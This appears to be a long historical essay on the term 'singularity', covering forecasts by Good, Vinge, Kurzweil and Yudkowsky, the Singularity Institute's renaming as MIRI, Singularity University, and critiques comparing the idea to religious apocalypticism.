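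Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about technology than about history. To be confident of the transformation, one must believe that machines can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past will hold, and that innovations will outpace the obstacles to further innovation. Technical experts can't settle any of these questions through their expertise. Fisher and Severini make the same criticism of Modis, who also fits one type of curve to very different processes and has to treat every important war or discovery as an event outside his model. They don't conclude that the believers are wrong. They also blame universities for leaving the subject to outsiders, since humanities and social science departments had for years ignored questions about technology over such long periods.

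This is a fair criticism of the charts that begin with the origin of life, but it weakens the forecast for 2029 less, because that forecast depends on a few decades of data about computers. The evidence also no longer consists of extrapolation alone, since anyone can now test machines that do much of what Kurzweil predicted.

### What engineers and AI researchers said

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. According to the announcement reprinted by Nanowerk (2008), the editors invited half a dozen specialists, most of whom had not publicly taken sides, to consider the idea "in all its loopy glory". The editors thought singularitarians were too fixated on avoiding death, but they expected life to become much more interesting as computers grew "stupendously powerful" and began to fuse with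 biology. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction by the editor Glenn Zorpette, says in its subtitle that technology will change people's lives but "won't make them indefinitely long".

One article in the issue criticized extrapolation from short runs of data. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and in 2006 they could send 40. The argument was that if this trend continued, such links would be as fast as speech by 2020, but no product that fast was in general use by then.

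The engineers had objected mostly to immortality, but leading AI researchers also doubted the intelligence explosion. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), names Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view. It reports "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control.

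The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. It thought the alarm came from outside the field, and mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it. Horvitz and Selman wrote that researchers inside the field openly found progress "somewhat disappointing". Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms. The report records no such request for "singularity". So in 2009 an elite group of AI researchers doubted both ideas, but some of them thought Good's term was at least worth defining precisely.

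Their confidence did not last. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, the panel's co-chair Selman recalls that warnings had seemed alarmist in 2009, but says that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributes the change mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. In March 2025 the association published a new report on the future of AI research, and Horvitz joined a video discussion of one of its topics, the development of artificial general intelligence (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). The subject had become respectable enough to have its own chapter in the report, under a name not associated with Kurzweil.

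### The forecasts in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and do a growing share of AI research. They still work largely under human direction, and none can do everything a person can.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the twentieth century | Missed |
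| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | Open; true in some fields |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity in 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computers that read and understand documents by the 2010s | Roughly right, a few years late |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | The capacity of a human brain for $1,000 around 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine that passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open; looks plausible |
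| Kurzweil, 2002 | The singularity around 2045 | Open |

Good and Yudkowsky predicted dates that were too early. Vinge and Kurzweil chose later ones, and they now look closer to the truth than the sceptics of 2009 and 2011, at least about what machines can do. Kurzweil deserves particular credit for his 2029 forecast, which he stood by for years when most AI researchers thought it absurd.

He was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected supercomputers to match the brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010, but the first machine with that peak speed came in 2012. The best consumer graphics chips of 2023 fell short of his forecast for $1,000 of computing by a factor of at least ten. Computing power per dollar grew more slowly than he predicted, and higher spending made up much of the difference. Brain scanning, which he considered the most promising source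 of software, contributed little.

Kurzweil's forecasts about bodies and everyday life have been the least accurate. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he expected that by 2009 computers would be built into glasses and contact lenses, which would write images directly onto the retina and surround the wearer with virtual reality. In his 2005 book, he predicted that nanotechnology in the 2020s could make almost any product from cheap raw materials. No such nanotechnology exists, and neither do robots that travel through the brain.

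Kurzweil also recalls a 2003 conference where James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that such drugs would take five to ten years, because researchers had already blocked the relevant gene in mice. Highly effective weight-loss drugs became widely available about eighteen years later, and they work mainly by reducing appetite. Clinical trials and human biology have not kept pace with computing, and the life extension that Kurzweil added to the meaning of "singularity" depends on both.

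## The Singularity Institute, the Singularity Summit and Singularity University

Between 2000 and 2008, two organizations and a conference adopted names containing the word "singularity", but they used it differently. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity, meant Good's intelligence explosion. Singularity University, which sells courses to executives, meant the upheaval that fast-improving technologies cause in business. The Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, was open to almost any meaning. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and many people have since said that it did so to get away from a discredited word, which is partly true.

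### A plan to cause a singularity

The institute grew out of *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians and two other mailing lists on 1 January 2000, when he was 20. He described it as a plan for changing the future, not a forecast. He wanted programmers to build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005, though he thought neither was the most likely date. He chose them because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist before anyone could use nanotechnology in a war.

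Vinge had used "singularity" for an event that people might have to survive. Yudkowsky turned it into a goal, which he defined as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. The Extropian Mark Potts had coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept, but Yudkowsky and his allies used it for people who worked to bring the singularity about.

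Under the plan, volunteers would write the core of the AI as free software, and companies would build an industry on it. Yudkowsky expected this industry to begin with tools that help programmers, because he saw source code as "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". He was right that such tools would sell, but his prediction was about twenty years early. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians, but he wanted supporters to be ready to fight regulation of AI, and to evade it if they lost. A non-profit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and the final project.

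Yudkowsky founded the institute that July with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By September he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete because he now believed a small private team could build the seed AI without an industry's support.

### The turn to safety

In the plan, the danger was nanotechnology, and AI was meant to save humanity from it. Yudkowsky was content to let the seed AI improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Between 2000 and 2003 he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He was already working on the problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), where he asked whether such a mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile" and described a design meant to make it benevolent.

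On his website, Yudkowsky illustrates why the starting design matters. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then kill people and he does not want that now. A mind that can modify itself precisely should likewise refuse changes to its basic goals. The goals of the first mind able to improve itself could therefore determine the future, and its makers may get only one chance to choose them. Yudkowsky also says that he considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, including the plan that led to the institute.

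The institute's official mission changed more slowly. According to Timelines Wiki, it was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006, so the wording included safety from the start, but as a property of an AI the institute would build. From 2007 the institute aimed at "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI, and in 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The 2013 version lists building a superhuman AI last, after research, public awareness and advice, and only "as necessary". By 2023 Yudkowsky was campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development.

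The name "Singularity Institute" therefore suited the organization less each year. It had suited people trying to bring about a singularity, and a stranger would reasonably assume that the staff were enthusiastic about one.

### The Summits

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started the Singularity Summit in 2006. Thiel had become the institute's best-known donor the previous winter, when he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans made a similar offer of $125,000 in 2010. The institute called both appeals the "Singularity Challenge".

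The first Summit, the 2006 meeting where Hofstadter spoke, lasted one day.

| Year | Place | Some of the speakers besides Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Philosopher Nick Bostrom, environmental writer Bill McKibben, Max More |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Roboticist Rodney Brooks, AI researcher Peter Norvig |
| 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, science journalist John Horgan, Intel's technology chief Justin Rattner |
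| 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, Robin Hanson, psychologist Gary Marcus |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year |
| 2011 | New York | Neuroscientist Christof Koch, economist Tyler Cowen |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell |

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* puts the event's regular audience at more than 800 scientists, entrepreneurs and academics. The institute gave a figure of about 1,000 in a description of itself that IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, circulated before a visit in December 2012.

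Many of these speakers were eminent, and Kahneman had won a Nobel prize. Between 2006 and 2012, plenty of respected scientists were evidently willing to speak at an event with "singularity" in its name. This is some evidence that the word was not yet too disreputable for them to be associated with. Their willingness to speak is weaker than academic standing, because nobody reviews a conference talk as a journal reviews a paper, and several speakers were there to disagree. McKibben, for example, had written a book against the kind of future Kurzweil wanted.

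Apart from the hosts, only Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits. The institute's researchers did not rely on his curves of accelerating change, and in 2007 Yudkowsky placed him in a different school from his own. Yet every year the institute gave the idea's best-known advocate a place on its stage. A supporter remarked in 2012 that the Summit brought in much of the institute's revenue.

### A university for fast-improving technologies

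According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, got the idea for a new kind of university while reading *The Singularity Is Near*. He proposed it to Kurzweil over dinner in 2008. They announced the school in February 2009 with support from Google and Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. The founders told reporters that the school would help people apply fast-developing technologies to "humanity's grandest challenges" (Los Angeles Times, *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, 2009).

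NASA leased space at Ames to the school and announced a nine-week graduate programme covering ten fields, a ten-day course for managers and a three-day course for chief executives. The graduate programme cost $25,000. Singularity University has never been an accredited university.

Singularity University used the word more loosely than Kurzweil did. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter by a writer who takes superintelligence seriously, describes the school's usage as roughly a synonym for disruption, as when digital photography displaced film. A technology that improves exponentially falls short of its enthusiasts' promises for years, then suddenly overtakes the old product, and companies complain that nobody warned them. This is a reasonable subject for a business course, but it means there are many singularities, one for each industry, and several have already happened.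 None of them requires machines more intelligent than people or a future that nobody can foresee.

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, the blogger who writes as Socrates (2015) told a meeting organised by Singularity University's Dutch branch that the school is "not about the singularity and is not even a university". He reports that Rob Nail, who ran the school, then phoned to say that some of his points were good and some bad, but did not specify which.

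### Why the institute changed its name

The institute was considering dropping the word from its name months before it sold the Summit. Some time between May and September 2012, a staff member asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, to *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*. The request began with a story about a potential supporter who had sent the institute's short summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether the group was serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, although the summary did not mention them. A friend in Britain never used the word when he talked about the risks of AI, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

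The staff member blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book for changing what most people took the word to mean, but acknowledged in the same post that it still often meant an intelligence explosion in the technical literature. The institute was therefore worried about what outsiders assumed, not about specialists abandoning the term. The staff member also considered a new name within the next year very unlikely.

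The suggested names included the Center for AI Safety, A.I. Impacts Research and the I.J. Good Institute. Other organisations now use the first name and a shortened form of the second, AI Impacts. One reader supported a change, having seen "a prestigious academic type" dismiss the institute out of hand because of its name. Another doubted that a new name would win over such people, since many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. Others said that the old name attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, or complained that the case for an expensive and risky change was based on anecdotes.

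Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the Summit. 33rd Square's blog report *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) adds that the university bought the rights to the name "Singularity Institute", days after taking over the website Singularity Hub. The institute presented the sale as part of a change in its work. Its director wrote in the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute had spent twelve years mostly on building a movement and had done this well enough to move on.

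On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, MIRI. It said it had agreed to the change when it sold the Summit, "to avoid brand confusion between the Singularity Institute and Singularity University". It also cited market research in which researchers said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that an organisation's work may change while its name stays the same. MIRI gave the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Institute for Advanced Study as examples of suitably general names.

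MIRI made the remark about partisan names in response to the worry that its new name did not describe its work in any detail. People sometimes read the remark as an admission that "singularity" had become embarrassing, but the point applies to any name that commits an organization's staff to a conclusion. It would have counted against "Center for AI Safety" too, though few names sound more partisan than "Singularity Institute".

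Supporters argued about the motive for the name change as soon as it was announced. One thought it looked like an attempt to escape the old name's negative image. Another replied by quoting the explanation about brand confusion, but a third had seen the two organisations mixed up online only once, in a British newspaper. People who dealt with the public had seen the confusion constantly. One said almost every journalist confused the institute with the university. Another had explained the sale of the Summit to a man who then wrote to congratulate him on acquiring it and to offer him a product. Someone staying in the San Francisco area had a friend who said they knew "loads of people" at the institute. He had heard of none of them, and eventually worked out that they were all from the university.

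The confusion was real, but it did harm mainly because of what people thought of the university and of Kurzweil, so the official reason and the popular story describe much the same problem. One supporter wrote that academics tended to lump the university, the Summit and the institute together, and that they saw the university's fees as a sign of a scam and Kurzweil's ideas as naive. Another said that when he mentioned the institute in a pub, anyone who knew the word "singularity" answered "ah, Kurzweil!"

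Yudkowsky has criticized the word more bluntly than MIRI has. On his website, he writes that the term had a much narrower meaning when he helped to found the institute and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and he tells readers to forget it. This passage uses the institute's new name, so it was revised after the renaming. But another entry on the same page lists a book as due in late 2006, so his dislike of the word may be much older than the sale.

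It is still an exaggeration to say that the institute fled the word "singularity". The sale set the timing of the name change, and the staff said they were fond of the old name. They also kept the idea. Two days after announcing the new name, MIRI published *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a book by its director, Luke Muehlhauser, with Good's term in the title. The institute did also move toward research. In *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser reported that the staff member who had helped build up the Summit had left, and that four people had spent a week on the mathematics of how a system can reason about its own reasoning.

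The sale also shows that the word was losing value only for some people, since a training company was paying to acquire everything with "Singularity" in its name in the same months that researchers found the word a handicap.

### A brand and a hypothesis

Companies and researchers need different things from a word. Researchers need its meaning to be specific enough that others can tell whether their claims are wrong. If "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, for example, a critic can ask whether each improvement in a machine makes the next one easier. Rivals and critics must also be free to use the word in the same sense, or they cannot argue about the same claim.

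A company wants a brand that is memorable and broad enough to cover whatever it later decides to teach. It loses nothing if its customers cannot define the word, and it would prefer that nobody else use it. In 2012, one supporter noticed that people around Singularity University said "I was at Singularity" when they meant the school, or used the word for new technology in general. He thought some of them might not know what Kurzweil meant by it.

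When both kinds of use are common, a listener learns little about the speaker from the word. The AI researcher who received the institute's summary answered an argument that was not in it. Someone who enrolled at the university to learn about superintelligence would have been equally misled. Explaining the difference did not help much. As a reader of the request for names pointed out, an outsider could dismiss it as "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people obsessed with technology curves.

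The Singularity Institute was partly responsible for the word's vagueness. It had used "singularity" as a brand in its fundraising appeals and above all for the Summit, where a broad meaning helped attract attendees. Its researchers then found that they could not use the same word for one exact claim.

### Singularity University since 2013

In 2013 the university became a for-profit benefit corporation, a company legally committed to some public good besides profit. In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation into the university's earlier years, alleging that a teacher had sexually harassed a student, that an executive had aided a theft, and that the school had discriminated against staff. It also reported that Google had ended a grant of $1.5 million a year. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, the chief executive, Nail (2018), replied that the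 story contained factual errors and that a number of the misleading items dated from before the school became a benefit corporation.

Investors including Boeing put in $32 million that year, but the company continued to decline. In November 2019 Bloomberg reported that Nail was leaving and that the company would cut staff. Slashdot excerpted the story in *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. The company also moved out of the NASA site that year. In February 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Diamandis had led a mostly maskless event in Santa Monica, in breach of a local stay-at-home order, and that COVID-19 had spread among attendees.

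The company survived and still markets itself under the name. Singularity University (2025) announced its first online courses in August of that year, beginning with an "Exponential Primer" by Diamandis. Its main product in late 2026 is a five-day programme in Silicon Valley for senior leaders. In *Education for exponential times*, the company claims more than 15,000 alumni and takes as its premise Kurzweil's 2001 estimate that a single century will bring 20,000 years of progress. It now calls itself "Singularity", but it does not explain what a singularity is in this account of itself.

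## The charge that the singularity is a religious idea

People who dismiss the singularity often call it "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else to the disasters of the last days. The joke implies that clever unbelievers have invented their own heaven, based on computers. Philosophers and scholars of religion have made the same charge more carefully.

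### A joke from a novel

According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in Ken MacLeod's science fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a conversation with Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere, but Stross could not remember the source.

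*The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls MacLeod's line "clearly dismissive and ironic". In the story, however, the nerds turn out to be right. Sullivan (2005) told a science fiction newsgroup in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* that they had their Rapture and remained conscious afterwards. He thought the comparison suited only the most extreme version of the singularity, the "Technorapture", in which technology surges within hours and everybody on Earth is uploaded and perhaps vanishes. The main example is Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where the disappearance of humanity is a plot device. Vinge's 1993 paper contains no such scene.

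The line soon became a stock description of the singularity. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, put it in brackets after "the Singularity", as if to explain the word. A New York Times article credited it to MacLeod and added a remark by Kevin Kelly that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Stross and Cory Doctorow made it the title of a novel, and Doctorow admitted in his introduction to a story that appeared in The Infinite Matrix (2006) that they had "nicked" it from MacLeod. IEEE Spectrum titled its 2008 report "Waiting for the Rapture", and Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the singularity science fiction's "Faith-Based Initiative".

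The novelists were less scornful of the idea than their title suggests. Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence", and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" who would find an upload to AI heaven rather cool but did not expect one. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, he corrected readers who took him for a believer, summarizing his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist" before giving his reasons at length.

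Other people used the comparison in place of an argument. In the forum discussion *A satirical rendering of Transhumanism* (2008), one commenter called transhumanism "Rapture 2.0", admitted that this was based on a superficial understanding, and added, "I don't care enough to correct myself or be corrected." Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that critics were using the phrase to deny that there was anything to debate. Eden had co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a scholarly volume on the subject, so he had an interest in the matter, but the forum comment is a fair example of what he meant.

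### Apocalyptic themes in books about robots

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular AI books, namely Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*, with the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and Jewish apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. Geraci found that both groups of writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies to live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil feel alienated because brains learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Their new world is a universe of computation, which people enter by copying their minds into machines.

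Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add dualism, the division of the world into a valuable part and a worthless one. The ancient writers set good against evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil prefer mind to body and software to hardware. Geraci and Robinson also see the same sequence of events in both. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the world, and in the robotics books, technology produces an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life.

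The match is much closer for these two authors than for Vinge.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil | Vinge in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coming break in history | God defeats evil and founds a new kingdom | Machines surpass people, and minds move into computers | Superhuman intelligence ends the human era |
| Certainty | God has already decided it | Evolution makes it inevitable | Hard to prevent, but it might not happen |
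| Escape from death | The saved receive glorified bodies | People live on as software | Very long life is possible, and so is extinction |
| Return of the dead | Resurrection | Detailed simulations of dead people | Not a theme |
| A chosen group | The righteous | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| A date | Soon | Within decades; Kurzweil says 2045 | Between 2005 and 2030 |

The idea of a chosen group is the weakest of these parallels. Geraci does not include it in his lists, and Kurzweil expects everyone to benefit. The idea comes mainly from the joke, in which nerds are the ones saved. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan comes closer, since a small team would build the machine that decided the future, but the team was supposed to build it on behalf of everyone.

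Geraci argues that the parallels come from the culture the authors grew up in, and he uses Japan as a comparison. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese writers on robots could therefore treat machines as sacred without expecting them to free people from their bodies. This is some evidence that technology alone does not produce the apocalyptic story, but it compares only two cultures, and Geraci asks for considerably more data.

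His evidence about the story's influence is mixed too. He found that 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, but he recruited them partly through a hobby website, which probably attracted keen readers. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the claims before. By contrast, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote that singularity books were as common in computer science departments "as Rapture images are in an evangelical bookstore". Lanier was not a neutral observer, as he had been attacking the "resplendent dogma" of his colleagues since *One Half a Manifesto* (2000).

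Geraci says Kurzweil's promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect what governments and companies fund, and he does not try to refute them. Kurzweil testified in favour of a nanotechnology bill that Congress passed in 2003, and in a 2007 report a congressional committee discussed the singularity when assessing nanotechnology's importance. Geraci wants people to debate the religious part of such arguments openly. He notes that Kurzweil is candid about it, having called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion.

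Geraci also counts transhumanist groups as religious, although most of their members disagree. He relies on the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it is to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition is so broad that a seminar on animal rights would come close to meeting it, so a group can satisfy it without believing anything on faith.

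The anthropologist Beth Singler later did fieldwork among transhumanists and people who fear superintelligence, and found anxiety beneath both the hope and the despair. Syed Mustafa Ali criticized Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism. Campa's *Il culto della singolarità* (2018) places the singularity in a long series of Western attempts to replace traditional religion with one that suits science. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) argues that AI can be seen as a millenarian project, one that looks forward to a perfect age, because human-level AI always seems to lie in the future. The field's record of missed predictions fits this view, but fusion power has also stayed in the future for decades, and few people would call it a religion. AI researchers have also reached many of their earlier goals.

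These scholars discuss the singularity in peer-reviewed journals, but as a belief held by others. Their writing about it does not give the term academic standing, any more than historians give astrology academic standing by writing about it.

### Immortal software

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the promise of eternal life in an essay for *Singularity Hypotheses*. She used the term "technological supernaturalism" for the belief that future machines will resurrect people as software. She compared the writings of Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler with passages from Isaiah, Paul, Anselm and Maimonides. Tipler, for example, thinks an intelligence at the end of the universe will revive the dead because it loves them. Proudfoot objected that nobody has grounds to expect such a being to share human feelings.

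She also examined whether a copied mind would be the same person. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern, so copying the pattern preserves the person. But a machine could make two copies from one scan. If both were the original person, they would be identical with each other, yet they are two separate beings who can live different lives. If neither is the original, it is hard to see why a single copy would be the original merely because nobody made a second one. Some philosophers answer that survival doesn't require strict identity. The puzzle applies to uploading but not to Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't require a human mind inside the machine.

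To explain why people accept the promise, Proudfoot used terror management theory, according to which people adopt beliefs that protect them from the fear of death. She added that none of this refutes the singularity hypothesis, any more than it refutes the claims of traditional religion. In a reply, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen accepted the parallels but thought the psychological explanation unnecessary. In his view, the idea of an afterlife is so common that even a firm atheist may adopt it and look for a scientific version.

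### Belief without evidence

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, were less interested in themes than in reasons. They consider beliefs about things that are momentous and that nobody has seen, and distinguish three views of what could justify them:

- rationalism, which requires a proof or at least a good deductive argument;
- empiricism, which requires direct perception of the thing;
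- fideism, which permits or even recommends belief without evidence.

The Bringsjords find neither a sound argument nor an observation in favour of the singularity, and conclude that its believers are fideists. They call the belief "a religious view of the lowest order", but they do not use "religious" as an insult in itself. They rank Descartes and Leibniz, who gave arguments for God, above singularitarians.

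Their longer chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, written with Paul Bello, attacks the premise that people will eventually build human-level AI. It argues that the premise is not certain, because human minds may be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can, in which case ordinary computers will never equal them. This is correct but shows very little, because there is no good evidence that brains have such powers and a forecast does not need to be certain. The chapter accepts that the singularity may still come.

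Vinge replied in the same volume that pure rationalism was not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some of them had a little faith, since entrepreneurs without any would fail less often but also invent less. His point exposes a gap in the three-way scheme. A forecast of sea levels in 2100 isn't an act of faith, even though it rests on neither a proof nor an observation of that year. The Bringsjords mention weaker forms of rationalism and empiricism that might allow for such forecasts. But if those forms count, the question is how strong the evidence for the singularity is, and calling the idea religious doesn't help answer it.

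The observation they offered against the singularity is also out of date. They wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse in natural language, which was reasonable in 2011. Machines in 2026 converse fluently, so anyone who applies the same empiricist test today has to count this in the singularity's favour.

### What a resemblance can prove

A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. Whether machines can design better machines depends on computers and the difficulty of research, not on the hopes of the people who discuss it. But the resemblance is relevant to how much weight to give those people's confidence.

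Suppose an outsider thinks a forecast is as likely to be true as false, then learns that a group of clever people believe it. If the probability that they would believe it is 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, the odds in its favour rise from even to 4 to 1. But if they long for immortality, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8. The odds then rise only to 9 to 8, and the outsider has learned almost nothing from their belief. Their wishful thinking weakens their belief as evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast less likely than the outsider first thought.

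The suspicion is stronger for uploading and the end of ageing, where people have the most to hope for and the least to measure, than for the price of computing. Kelly's remark about utopias fits Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045, but even in his case it is only a reason to check his argument for that date.

Yudkowsky had similarly complained in his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that people who say "geek religion" address none of the three schools' claims. He wanted "an internal structure of argument", with premises that a critic could deny. The complaint is fair against people who only make the joke, but less fair to Geraci, who was studying the movement's culture, or to Proudfoot, who did examine the arguments.

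Another reply is that many of these forecasts offer no comfort. Eden distinguishes two scenarios called the singularity. In one, people enhance themselves and escape disease and ageing. In the other, machines surpass people and may destroy them. Fear of death can explain the appeal of the first much better than that of the second. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky doubted that even a ruler able to make any reasonable law could delay AI for very long, and said he "wouldn't feel relaxed" about the outcome. The apocalypses that Geraci studied also contain terrible destruction, but they promise that the righteous will survive it, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast offers no such promise to people who heeded his warning.

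This reply has limits, because a belief can attract people without consoling them. Someone who expects the end of the world may gain a sense of importance, a community and an urgent task. Singler's finding that anxiety lies behind both hope and despair suggests that pessimists may also have motives unrelated to the evidence. Sceptics may have such motives too, since it is comforting to think that the human mind has no rival and that the world will stay much as it is. That comfort does not prove the sceptics wrong.

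Forecasts about AI also differ from prophecies in that people can check them along the way. Geraci and Robinson's symposium grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, on the lawn of the Panacea Society, whose members had believed that the Garden of Eden once stood there and had waited for Jesus to return. The last member, who died in 2012 still waiting, could not have observed anything that showed whether his return was getting closer. People who forecast AI can name intermediate steps, such as machines that converse or do research, and see whether they arrive.

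Some religious people do not regard the comparison as an objection. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agreed with a writer in *H+ Magazine* that the singularity is not a religion, but considered it compatible with religious views. Others find the comparison useful. The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, a centre for theology and science, calls the movement "a kind of secular religion". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's reading to current promises that technology will free people from the body.

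### A machine-learning researcher reads Bostrom

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, also made the charge in a 2016 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He read the book because the public took it to be about his field, although Bostrom is a philosopher. Lawrence wrote that the book's story develops through "the singularity", which he called "a new religion for the areligious".

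Lawrence had arguments besides that remark. He compared self-improving AI to nineteenth-century machine tools. Better lathes made better parts, which went into better lathes. But engineers found each gain in precision harder than the last, and no lathe can shave off an atom, so the cycle did not lead to the perfect precision an enthusiast might have predicted. Lawrence expected intelligence to have limits too, because predictions grow less certain the further ahead one looks, and past some point extra computing power does not help. He also complained that Bostrom never defined intelligence, paid little attention to uncertainty and said almost nothing about data, which had driven the recent advances.

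These are serious objections, though the analogy with lathes proves less than Lawrence suggests. It shows that improvement must stop somewhere, but the limit for machines could still be far above human ability. He was right about the importance of data, and that point doesn't depend on anyone's views about religion.

Bostrom had avoided the word "singularity" in his own arguments, partly because of its millenarian connotations. Lawrence still applied both the word and the religious charge to Bostrom's book.

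## David Chalmers's 2010 paper and the replies to it

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the singularity. He listed the exceptions he could think of in a footnote: work by Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec; two symposia that Hofstadter organised at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000; and some activities at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. If this account is right, "singularity" had little academic standing by 2010. Chalmers called academics' resistance to the idea "a shame" and hoped to bring the subject to philosophers and scientists.

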